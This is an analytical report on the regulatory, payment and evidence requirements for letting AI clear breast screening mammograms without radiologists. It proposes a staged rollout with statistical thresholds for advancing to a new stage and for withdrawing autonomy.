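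AI products for breast cancer screening have come to market in the United States as aids to radiologists. TechTarget's *Researchers Suggest Changes to FDA Oversight of AI Breast Cancer Screening* summarises an older commentary by Yale researchers on nine such products. The evidence for them consisted mainly of sensitivity, specificity and AUC, measured against biopsy results. The researchers objected that finding more cancer does not necessarily improve health, because it can also bring false alarms and overdiagnosis.

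Software that reports mammograms without a radiologist would have a different purpose from aids that help radiologists read them, so those aids could not serve as its predicate. It would have to go through De Novo classification or premarket approval. IDx-DR, the eye-screening system, went through De Novo in 2018, after a trial that compared the software alone with an independent and better test.

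The FDA notes that a device it classifies through De Novo can become the predicate for later ones. AEYE's eye system, for example, followed its rival IDx-DR through the easier 510(k) route. The first autonomous breast product to succeed would therefore matter more than the rest, because it would set the standard for its competitors. If its non-inferiority margin were loose, each successor could be slightly worse than the last and still pass as equivalent, a problem that Schumi and Wittes call "technocreep".

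A company can also ask the FDA to approve future updates in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes, the tests each must pass, and the likely benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts it, the company can release those updates without a new application. Such a plan suits new versions of an AI that must pass a paired test on the same images. The company can't use it to turn an aid into an autonomous reader, because the changes have to stay within the product's intended use.

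### Would the FDA accept data from routine use?

The FDA accepts real-world evidence. Under its guidance for devices, updated in December 2025, it considers whether the data are relevant to the question and reliable enough to answer it. The FDA also no longer always requires companies to submit identifiable data on individual patients, which could make large foreign screening databases easier to use.

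Data such as PRAIM's would probably pass the reliability test, since screening programmes record recalls and biopsies carefully. Relevance is harder to show because the data come from European women, most of whose examinations were read by two people, and confirm cancer mainly in women who were recalled. An American application for autonomous triage would need at least a follow-up of the women the AI would have cleared, and probably a comparison with American readers.

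But an American clinic that let AI clear mammograms alone would break federal law even if the FDA had authorised the software for that use. The Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992 requires a qualified physician to interpret mammograms, and the regulations under it require each report to name that physician. The FDA enforces these rules and can approve alternatives to its own regulations, but it can't waive the Act itself.

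### The petition to check after sale instead of before

In October 2025 Harrison.ai, an Australian maker of radiology AI, petitioned the FDA to replace some checks before sale with monitoring after sale. The FDA published the petition for comment on 29 December. The petition covered four types of software that detect, diagnose or triage findings in medical images. Under the proposal, a company that already had a 510(k) clearance for a related type could have sold further products without a new 510(k), as long as it monitored the products, trained users and gave users clear information.

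Carey, in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, reports the argument that manufacturers often sell a much narrower version of a product in the United States than elsewhere, because American review is burdensome and poorly suited to fast-changing software. Harrison.ai would have gained from the exemption, but the gap it describes between American and foreign products is real, and delaying a tool can also harm patients.

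To exempt a device type, the FDA generally considers four factors:

1. The device has no significant history of misleading claims or inherent risks.
2. The features that make it safe and effective are well established.
3. Users would readily notice a harmful change before it did damage, or the change would not materially raise the risk of a wrong diagnosis.
4. Changes are unlikely to move the device into a different class.

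Only the third factor relates to monitoring. Harrison.ai argued that radiologists would notice a fault because they look at the images themselves.

The American College of Radiology (2026), the main professional body of American radiologists, neither endorsed nor flatly opposed the petition, but its members raised many objections. They argued that a clearance for one product doesn't show that a company can build a different one, and that a large number of exempt products could exceed the FDA's capacity to find and correct problems. They also said that hospitals would have to check the software, with no dedicated payment for validation or monitoring, and that small practices would have to trust the manufacturer.

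The College was also sceptical about the FDA's existing database of device problems, because it depends on people sending in complaints. A radiologist who disagrees with the AI usually writes her own conclusion in the report without filing a complaint. If the FDA granted the petition, the College wanted it to require manufacturers to supply exempt products only to sites under contract to take part in an independent national registry. The College runs such a registry, so it has an interest in the proposal, but the argument for an outside check on manufacturers doesn't depend on who provides it.

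The FDA rejected the petition on 1 April 2026, about three weeks before it would have been granted automatically if the agency had not responded. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that most of the comments opposed the petition. Harrison.ai's account, *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, counts 48 comments and describes a wide range of views. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* lists the limitations of monitoring after sale among the FDA's reasons for the rejection.

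The FDA answered the claim that radiologists would notice faults with an example from mammography. When AI flags a suspicious area, the radiologist often can't tell whether the flag is right until the woman has had a biopsy, and an error may harm her before anyone knows. The petition covered aids whose output a radiologist sees and can reject. The FDA's objection is much stronger for autonomous triage, because when AI clears a mammogram, no radiologist sees the output and no biopsy follows.

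The FDA also disclosed that over several years it had put every 510(k) application under one product code on hold, always for reasons that included poor performance testing or results. Many of the applicants already had a clearance for similar software. To the FDA, this shows that an earlier clearance does not guarantee sound evidence in a later application. Harrison.ai replies that a rule which every applicant fails may itself be the problem. The figure is consistent with both explanations, and choosing between them would require knowing how many products turned out to be less accurate than claimed once the FDA had asked for better data. Harrison.ai usefully suggests that the FDA record how often companies remove functions from a product in response to its comments.

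FDA's *CDRH New* (2026), a list of updates, records another Federal Register notice under the petition's title on 16 September 2026. The notice may mark a further stage in the dispute, or it may be the formal version of the April letter, because the law requires the FDA to publish its final decision on such a petition in the Federal Register.

Harrison.ai now wants the FDA to give more weight to data from AI that hospitals already use in Europe, Britain and Australia. This is reasonable for AI that assists radiologists, since the data describe the same arrangement that American radiologists would use. But the data are weaker evidence for AI that reads examinations alone because, as in PRAIM, radiologists were there to catch the errors.

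### Who could change the two-reader rule?

In Germany, two doctors must independently read every screening mammogram. A national contract between the insurers and the doctors' association requires this, as does the cancer-screening directive of the Federal Joint Committee, the body through which doctors, hospitals and insurers decide what statutory health insurance covers. Vara says it supplies more than half of the German programme, but screening centres can't use autonomous triage until both the directive and the contract change.

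The committee decides on new methods by their benefit, necessity and cost. It usually asks an independent institute to review the evidence, and gives most weight to outcomes that patients notice, such as survival and quality of life. A CE certificate is required for this review but does not replace it. In addition, federal radiation law permits X-ray screening of healthy people only under conditions that the government sets by ordinance.

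Britain's rule is formally easier to change, because the requirement for two readers per mammogram comes from the NHS programme's own standards, not an act of Parliament. The UK National Screening Committee reviews the evidence and advises ministers in the four nations, who decide. In 2021 it did not recommend AI for breast screening. The review it had commissioned found most AI systems less accurate than radiologists. Short follow-up may explain that finding, as Schurz and colleagues argue, but the review also cited a lack of prospective studies in real screening, which was a fair criticism at the time.

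EDITH is meant to supply those studies. Its results could support replacing one reader with AI. But at least one person reads every examination in all three groups, so a positive result would not answer the committee's question about autonomous triage. To answer it, Britain would need another study after EDITH.

Radiation law could also be an obstacle across Europe. A 2013 EU directive makes a practitioner clinically responsible for each medical X-ray, including the evaluation of the result. British regulations similarly require a recorded clinical evaluation of every exposure and assign the duties to people. Neither text was written with autonomous AI in mind. A government could decide that a practitioner fulfils the duty by approving and supervising the system, or that someone has to look at each image. A programme should find out which interpretation applies before it removes its human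 readers, because the CE certificate does not cover this.

### What payers want

A lack of insurance payment can keep AI from reading examinations without a doctor even where the rules allow it. In the United States, a new medical service needs a billing code before insurers routinely pay for it. According to the American College of Radiology, a service can get a permanent code only if it has any FDA clearance it needs, widespread use and robust published evidence. Widespread use is hard to achieve without payment, which favours companies that can afford to give a product away at first.

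Autonomous eye screening overcame this obstacle and has had its own American billing code since 2021. It had the advantage of giving many patients a test they would otherwise have gone without. In breast screening, the financial benefit comes from saving radiologists' time, so doctors who are paid for each reading would lose income. A payer would also have to decide who funds re-reading samples and following up interval cancers. If it pays only for the AI, programmes will have an incentive to do as little checking as the certificate allows.

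### The radiologists' societies

None of the main societies' published positions supports autonomous reading of mammograms. Schiaffino and colleagues, writing for the European Society of Breast Imaging, regard AI as an optional aid whose findings the radiologist may always overrule, without having to explain why in the report. They accept that AI could at least partly replace one of the two readers. Autonomous triage is incompatible with their position, because a radiologist can't overrule a result she never sees.

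Their reason is the absence of long-term outcomes. The recommendations date from August 2025, five months before MASAI's interval cancer results, which may justify more confidence in AI with one reader. The society is even stricter about tomosynthesis. It found too little evidence to recommend AI there even as an aid, although it said radiologists may use it. Vara received its tomosynthesis certificate ten months after these recommendations, so a certificate and a professional recommendation require different amounts of evidence.

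Schiaffino and colleagues also say they would wait for the last of the World Health Organization's four phases of evidence for medical AI before making a strong recommendation. The phases run from feasibility to durability, and the last involves continuous monitoring of performance in use.

The American College of Radiology says AI should augment expert judgement, not replace it, and wants users to be able to interpret the images without the software. In 2020, the College and the Radiological Society of North America told the FDA that the agency was unlikely to be able to assure the safety of autonomous radiology AI without stricter testing and surveillance. The College has since suggested a change that would help autonomous products. If only qualified radiologists may use an aid, the FDA could judge the software on its own accuracy and stop requiring evidence that it improves readers' performance.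 Harrison.ai wants the same change. For autonomous triage, the software's own accuracy is the only result that counts, because there is no reader to improve.

The arguments of radiologists' societies need close scrutiny because AI would reduce their members' work. The evidence supports their objections about missing outcome data and unpaid monitoring, and independent researchers raise the same objections.

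### What would persuade each body?

The table lists what each body has accepted or asked for, and what this implies for autonomous triage. The last column is a judgement except in the first row, because none of these bodies has yet ruled on such a system for breast screening.

| Body | What it has accepted or asked for | Probable grounds for autonomous triage |
|---|---|---|
| Notified body | A clinical evaluation that the manufacturer justifies | Vara cites PRAIM and its monitoring, and the certificate shows that the whole file was enough |
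| FDA | For IDx-DR, a trial of the software alone against a better test | A prospective study with follow-up of cleared women, and a change in mammography law |
| UK National Screening Committee | Prospective evidence from real screening | A British study in which nobody reads some examinations, with interval cancers counted |
| Federal Joint Committee (Germany) | Proof of benefit to patients | Comparative studies against double reading |
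| European Society of Breast Imaging | Long-term outcomes and continuous monitoring | Interval cancer results from autonomous use |
| American College of Radiology | Independent registries and qualified users | None at present |

Comparing the AI with radiologists during routine use would help meet the requirements in every row, but would probably be enough only for the first. The other bodies want to know what happens to women whom the AI clears, and most want that evidence to come from a comparison with current practice. A paired audit with full follow-up could provide much of this evidence, though it would not measure the harm from delayed diagnoses.

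The British and European requests for data on interval cancers from autonomous use can be met only after some programme has allowed that use. An authority that demands these data before giving any permission will never receive them, so it has to permit a limited study first.

Although the MDR permits secrecy, a screening authority can write into its software contracts that the vendor must publish information such as the certified threshold, the accepted miss rate and the clinical follow-up plan. Vara points to large screening tenders across Europe, and a programme that buys on that scale is in a good position to ask for this.

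## How could autonomy be extended in stages, and withdrawn?

A screening authority can limit the harm from a first study of autonomous triage by starting with the examinations least likely to contain cancer, having radiologists still read some of them, and stopping the study if those readings find too many cancers.

### Published proposals

*Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) and *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) propose stages of autonomy for clinical software in general, and *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes them for AI agents outside medicine. The US state of Utah already applies staged rules to AI that renews prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce describes the rules for one company, Doctronic, in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), and gives numerical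 criteria for another, Legion, in a later summary.

| Proposal | Stages | Grounds for advancing | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Clinical Harness* | Tests, silent mode, trial use under clinicians, monitored use | Criteria set in advance for each step | Named clinical and technical owners |
| Zabolotnii and colleagues | Alerts, reviewed recommendations, limited action | Accumulated evidence of safe, stable behaviour | People keep final responsibility |
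| *The Digital Apprentice* | Observation, then rising tiers for each skill | Evidence of competence at that skill | A person, on the record |
| Utah (Legion) | A doctor reviews each renewal before it is sent, then afterwards, then only a sample | Over 98% agreement in 250 cases, then over 99% in 1,000 | The state's AI office and its licensing division |

In *The Digital Apprentice*, an AI needs a person's approval to gain autonomy but loses it automatically when quality falls. That suits screening, because returning to human reading too late can lead to deaths, while returning unnecessarily wastes time. *ClinGuard* (2026) grants autonomy for one type of task, one version of the care pathway and one hospital unit at a time. A breast screening programme would need similarly narrow approvals, each for a particular AI version, threshold and type of machine at one site.

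Utah's criteria would not work for mammograms. In PRAIM, radiologists recalled 1.2% of the women whose examinations the software had tagged normal, an agreement rate of 98.8%. Almost all the disagreements were false alarms by the radiologists, and the 45 cancers barely affected the rate. Software that called every mammogram normal would agree with Norway's final decisions 96.8% of the time. 250 mammograms contain only one or two cancers. *From scanner to scalpel*, which adapts a framework for new surgical techniques to AI, advises against tying a stage to a fixed number of patients, because the number needed depends on how common the outcome is.

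### An illustrative path for 200,000 women a year

The criteria below are illustrative. Suppose a programme screens 200,000 women a year, recalls 3.2% of them and finds 6 cancers per 1,000 women screened (1,200 a year). It lets AI wrongly clear at most 2 in every 10,000 women cleared, counting only cancers that radiologists would have found. This limit is a value judgement, set slightly above PRAIM's rate of 1.7.

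| Stage | Who reads | Radiologists' readings a year |
|---|---|---|
| Silent mode, 1 year | Two radiologists read everything, and cannot see the AI's scores | 400,000 |
| Independent second reader, 1 year | One radiologist and the AI read everything | 200,000 |
| Clearing the lowest 30%, 2 years | AI alone clears a random half of these 60,000 examinations a year, and two radiologists read the other half. One radiologist and the AI read the rest. | 200,000 |
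| Clearing the lowest 50%, with no set end | AI alone clears a random four-fifths of these 100,000 examinations a year, and two radiologists read the other fifth. One radiologist and the AI read the rest. | 140,000 |

Clearing the lowest-risk 30% of examinations does not reduce the amount of reading from the year before, because two radiologists read so many of the low-risk ones. That stage is meant to collect evidence.

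| Stage | Data collected | Advance if | Go back if | Who approves the advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent mode | Cancers that radiologists find in the 60,000 lowest-scoring examinations | They find 5 or fewer | Care has not changed, so there is nothing to withdraw | Programme board |
| Independent second reader | Cancers, recalls, failed image transfers | At least 1,175 cancers, and recalls at or below 3.6% | Fewer than 255 cancers in a quarter, or recalls above 3.6% | Screening authority and ethics committee |
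| Clearing 30% | Cancers in the low-risk examinations that radiologists still read, and in those that the next stage would add | At most 5 cancers in the first group and 6 in the second, over two years | 4 cancers within 12 months in the first group | Screening authority |
| Clearing 50% | The same, plus interval cancers | No further stage planned | 3 cancers within 12 months in the low-risk examinations that radiologists still read | Not applicable |

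In the silent year, the limit of 2 cancers per 10,000 examinations would equal 12 cancers in the 60,000 lowest-scoring examinations. The AI would pass if radiologists found 5 or fewer, because the 95% confidence interval for 5 extends to 11.7. An AI that missed cancers at exactly the limit would pass about 2% of the time. In Norway's archive, the lowest-scoring half of examinations contained 0.4 detected cancers per 10,000, and an AI with that rate would pass 96% of the time.

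If screening finds 1,200 cancers in the silent year, finding at least 1,175 the next year is enough to rule out a 10% fall. The recall limit allows 800 more recalls a year. Hovda and colleagues assume that each recall takes one hour, so these would take about 0.6 of a radiologist's working year. A comparison between two years is weak evidence, so the screening authority should give more weight to randomised results such as EDITH's.

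Moving from 30% to 50% adds 40,000 examinations a year, or 80,000 over two years. A single radiologist has been reading these and would find about 88% of the cancers that two would find, so the limit of 16 cancers becomes 14. If the radiologist finds 6, the upper end of the interval is 13.1, which is below the limit. An AI as accurate as the one in the Norwegian archive would have between a 3% and about a 60% chance of failing this test, depending on how many of the missed cancers lie just below the higher threshold. If it fails, the programme should stay at 30%.

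The alarms for returning to an earlier stage rely on smaller numbers. The programme expects 300 cancers a quarter, and one alarm goes off if there are fewer than 255. Chance alone would trigger it in about one quarter in 250, and a real fall of 20% would trigger it about four times in five. When the AI clears 30% of examinations, an alarm set at 4 cancers would go off in about 3% of years at the Norwegian rate, and in 85% of years if the AI were missing cancers at the limit. When it clears 50%, an alarm set at 3 cancers would go off in 5% of years at the Norwegian rate and 76% at the limit.

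These counts are too slow to catch a sudden fault, so automatic checks such as Vara's ATMON should also be able to stop the AI. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* warns that an AI may keep making errors until enough data exist to confirm them, and asks for a simple way to switch it off. The lead radiologist at any site should therefore be able to return the site to human reading without asking permission. The manufacturer can also stop the AI, but should have no vote on restarting it or moving to the next stage.

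If autonomy is withdrawn, radiologists must also read the examinations that the AI has already cleared. If the fault may have begun three months before the alarm, they would have about 20,000 to read at the 50% stage. Reading them all once, at a minute each, would take about 330 hours.

Interval cancers are a poor criterion for advancing to the next stage in a programme of this size. Over two years, AI alone would clear 60,000 women, and radiologists would read the examinations of another 60,000 with equally low scores. At Norwegian rates, each group would have about 40 interval cancers, and chance could easily produce a difference of 18. Even if AI missed 12 cancers and all of them were diagnosed within two years, the difference would be too small to distinguish from chance. Waiting for these results would delay expansion by about two and a half years and reveal only a gross failure. The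 programme should still count interval cancers, and return to an earlier stage if there are clearly more in the group that AI cleared alone.

### Why the criteria must come first

Utah's experience with Doctronic shows that an agreement rate depends on how agreement is defined. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months, doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. If those requests count as disagreements, the rate is well below the 98% that Legion has to reach, but a company could argue that they don't count. If nobody has settled the definition before the results arrive, the people who want the project to continue can choose the one that favours them.

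The size of the first test is also unclear. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires doctors to review renewals for the first 250 patients before they reach a pharmacy, while Fortune (2026) reports 250 renewals for each category of medication. Reviewing 250 per category would produce several times as much evidence. Doctronic's own doctors judged the AI's recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, though the state has begun an independent review.

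Even clear criteria can mislead if a programme keeps testing an AI until it passes. Suppose an AI's rate of missed cancers is exactly at the limit, and a single test would wrongly pass it 2.5% of the time. If the programme repeats the test at five evenly spaced points as data accumulate, and extends the AI's autonomy at the first pass, the chance of a wrong pass rises to about 7%. With ten tests it is nearly 10%. The chance rises because more tests make it more likely that random variation will produce a pass at least once.

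Starting again with new data after each failure is worse. An AI whose true agreement with doctors is 97%, below Legion's standard, has a 13% chance of scoring above 98% in 250 cases. If the company could try four times with new cases, the chance of doing so at least once would exceed 40%.

The remedy is to fix the number of tests in advance and make each one stricter. With five tests, each would need a false-pass rate of about 0.8% to keep the overall rate at 2.5%. The illustrative path has one test per stage, on a set date. To keep the option of retesting after a third year at 30%, the programme has to plan for it at the start and make both tests stricter.

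A programme can check every day whether to withdraw autonomy, but should consider extending it only on the planned dates. Frequent checks for withdrawal produce more false alarms, which take up doctors' reading time but don't leave cancers undetected.

### Randomising women or sites

A registry-based trial randomly assigns women to groups within routine screening and takes outcomes from screening records and the cancer registry. Such a trial is cheap because the records already exist. The even split at the 30% stage is a small trial of this kind.

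Such a trial needs far fewer women if the AI scores every examination first and the programme randomises only the women the AI would clear. The other women's care would be the same in either group, so including them adds only chance variation. The lowest-scoring half of Norway's examinations had about 6.7 interval cancers per 10,000. Ruling out an increase of 2 per 10,000 in that half would take about 263,000 cleared women per group by the sample-size formula used earlier, or a little over a million screened. Randomising everyone who attends would take about 5.5 million to rule out the same harm. Both figures assume that every missed cancer is diagnosed before the next screen, and the trial has to be larger if some aren't.

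In a stepped-wedge trial, sites switch to the new method at randomly chosen dates until all of them use it. Suppose ten sites with 20,000 women a year each start with human reading, and two switch every six months. After three years, the sites will have screened 300,000 women before switching and 300,000 after. If the AI clears half, each group will include 150,000 low-risk women, well below the 263,000 needed.

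| | Staged path | Randomising cleared women | Stepped-wedge trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist time given up | About 0.8 working years annually at the 30% stage | About 1.3 working years annually | None at sites that have switched |
| Time | 4 years to reach the 50% stage | About 8 years in one programme, or 3.5 in five together | About 5.5 years |
| Doubt it removes | How many cancers radiologists would have found | Whether clearing leads to more interval cancers | How a whole site works with fewer readings |
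| Doubt it leaves | Harm from delayed diagnosis | Effects on staffing, since the same radiologists read for both groups | Whether new machines or other changes over time affected the result |

A stepped-wedge trial is a poor way to decide whether autonomous triage is safe. In this example, the last sites switch after two and a half years, before the interval cancer results from the first sites are complete. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of registered trials, associates the design with AI that is already part of routine care. The design would suit autonomous triage once a country has decided to adopt it and wants to learn from a staggered rollout.

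Randomising cleared women is the best test of the harm that matters most, but it needs several programmes to work together. A trial in one programme may take so long that the software is out of date by the end, a risk that *Radiology AI Deployment and Assessment Rubric (RADAR)* raises about long trials in general. Programmes could go through the stages separately, use the same random split, and pool their data on interval cancers.

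### Will the stages only ever advance?

Money, careers and habit all encourage people to move to the next stage of autonomy. In Utah, 11 of the 14 members of the medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic project, but the state refused because a doctor was still reviewing every prescription renewal. Doctronic's founders told Fortune that they hoped to move on to new prescriptions, such as antibiotics, if the system proves safe. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the state was adding projects in acne care and postpartum physical therapy, with outside evaluators. TechTarget quotes Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy researcher, warning of "scope creep", in which vendors change a product after its adoption without the same scrutiny.

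Adding projects does not give any one AI more autonomy. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* shows that Doctronic was still in its first phase after about three months. As a safeguard, the agreement ends after 12 months, and the state can cancel it sooner for any reason. A screening authority could do the same, so that permission to clear examinations lapses unless the authority renews it. Those who want the AI to continue would then have to justify it each time, and human readers would take over again if the renewal deadline were missed.

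### Could a programme still go back?

A programme can withdraw autonomy from the AI only if it still has enough radiologists to read the mammograms. For a programme with 200,000 examinations a year, returning from the 50% stage to full double reading would require 260,000 more readings a year, or about 4,300 hours at a minute each. In Norway, 95 radiologists read about 247,000 screening examinations in 2024. At that ratio, the programme would have about 77 radiologists, and each would have to spend about eight more working days a year on screen-reading. This is manageable if the programme has kept those radiologists, because screen-reading is a small part of a Norwegian breast radiologist's work. It would be harder in Britain, where Nash and colleagues put the shortfall of radiologists at 30% and expect it to reach 40% by 2028.

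Loss of skill is harder to assess. Nash and colleagues argue that radiologists need regular exposure to normal images to stay confident in calling an examination normal, but this is expert opinion and not a measured effect. In the illustrative programme, each radiologist's readings would fall from about 5,200 a year to 1,800. The programme could keep all its radiologists in practice with short lists, or give longer lists to fewer of them, which would preserve those readers' skill but leave fewer people to call on.

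A programme should therefore have to show that it can return to double reading before it moves to the next stage. It could test this once a year by going back to double reading for a week, which would take about an hour of each radiologist's time. If it can't find enough readers for that week, it isn't ready to move on.

### A harder mix for the remaining readers

When AI clears half the examinations, the rest contain about 12 cancers per 1,000 instead of 6. Nash and colleagues expect a list with more difficult cases to be more tiring, and think it may shift radiologists' judgement of what is normal. The rise in recalls in Córdoba is consistent with that. Nash and colleagues suggest more frequent breaks and mixed lists. The illustrative path already provides mixed lists, because at the 50% stage one in six of the examinations radiologists read would be a randomly selected low-risk one. The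 programme should also track each radiologist's recall rate, since an average can hide a large rise among a few of them.

### Waiting also harms women

A programme that already has two readers loses little radiologist time by moving slowly. After only one year, using AI as a second reader saves 200,000 readings a year. Letting AI clear half the examinations then saves another 60,000, or about 1,000 hours. Needless recalls may be a greater drawback of waiting. At PRAIM's rate, radiologists would recall about 1,200 of the 100,000 women whom AI could have cleared each year, nearly all of them without cancer. But Córdoba's experience suggests that more recalls among the remaining women could cancel the benefit of avoiding these recalls.

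The argument for speed is much stronger where mammograms wait weeks for a reader or are never read. In the London part of Google's NHS study, the AI took 17.7 minutes on average to return a result and the first human reader took 2.08 days, according to HospiMedica's *AI Boosts Breast Cancer Detection and Cuts Screening Workload*. If nobody would otherwise read the mammograms, an AI that misses some cancers can still be a large improvement, as AI screening was for Americans with diabetes who were not having eye examinations.

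A programme with few radiologists could skip the second-reader stage and rely on evidence from a country that uses the same software and machines. It should still test the AI on several thousand local examinations to check that images transfer properly and that the AI clears about the expected share. Its radiologists should read the flagged examinations first, because a woman with a suspicious mammogram needs further tests and perhaps a biopsy, which the AI can't provide.
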